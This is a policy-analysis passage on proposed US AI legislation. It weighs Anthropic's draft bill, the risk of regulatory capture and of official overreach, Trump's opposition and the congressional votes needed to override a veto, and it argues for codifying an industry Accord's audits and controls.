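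Anthropic's draft bill gives the critics some support, since a company that helps choose the conditions for blocking a model is unlikely to choose ones that would block its own. The claim about small competitors is weaker, because the June framework would exempt them, and a company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research can afford an audit. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the critics' charge, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, while the debate over AI is public.

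Le Pogam's better objection is that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. An agency that can stop a training run can favour one company or ruin another, and a president could put pressure on it. Amodei did, however, call for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions in his June essay. The right to appeal to a court helps, but a laboratory that won its appeal after six months would already have fallen behind its competitors. Fixed numerical limits would leave officials less discretion than capability thresholds do, which is a reason to prefer a compute cap even though it is crude.

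The most immediate obstacle is the President. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up what Trump asked of the companies on the day of the Accord: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Associated Press reported in September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. He can also veto a bill. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. They would need four Republican senators even to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that can block most bills in the Senate.

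A law that made the Accord's controls and audits compulsory would have the best chance of passing. The Accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps", and the six signatories could hardly call the duties unreasonable. The law would hold Microsoft and any other large American developer to the same rules, and it could give an auditor the right to see RL runs. A statutory limit on how much RL anyone may do would require Trump to change his mind, his party in Congress to revolt, or a different president to take office. Trump's term runs until January 2029.
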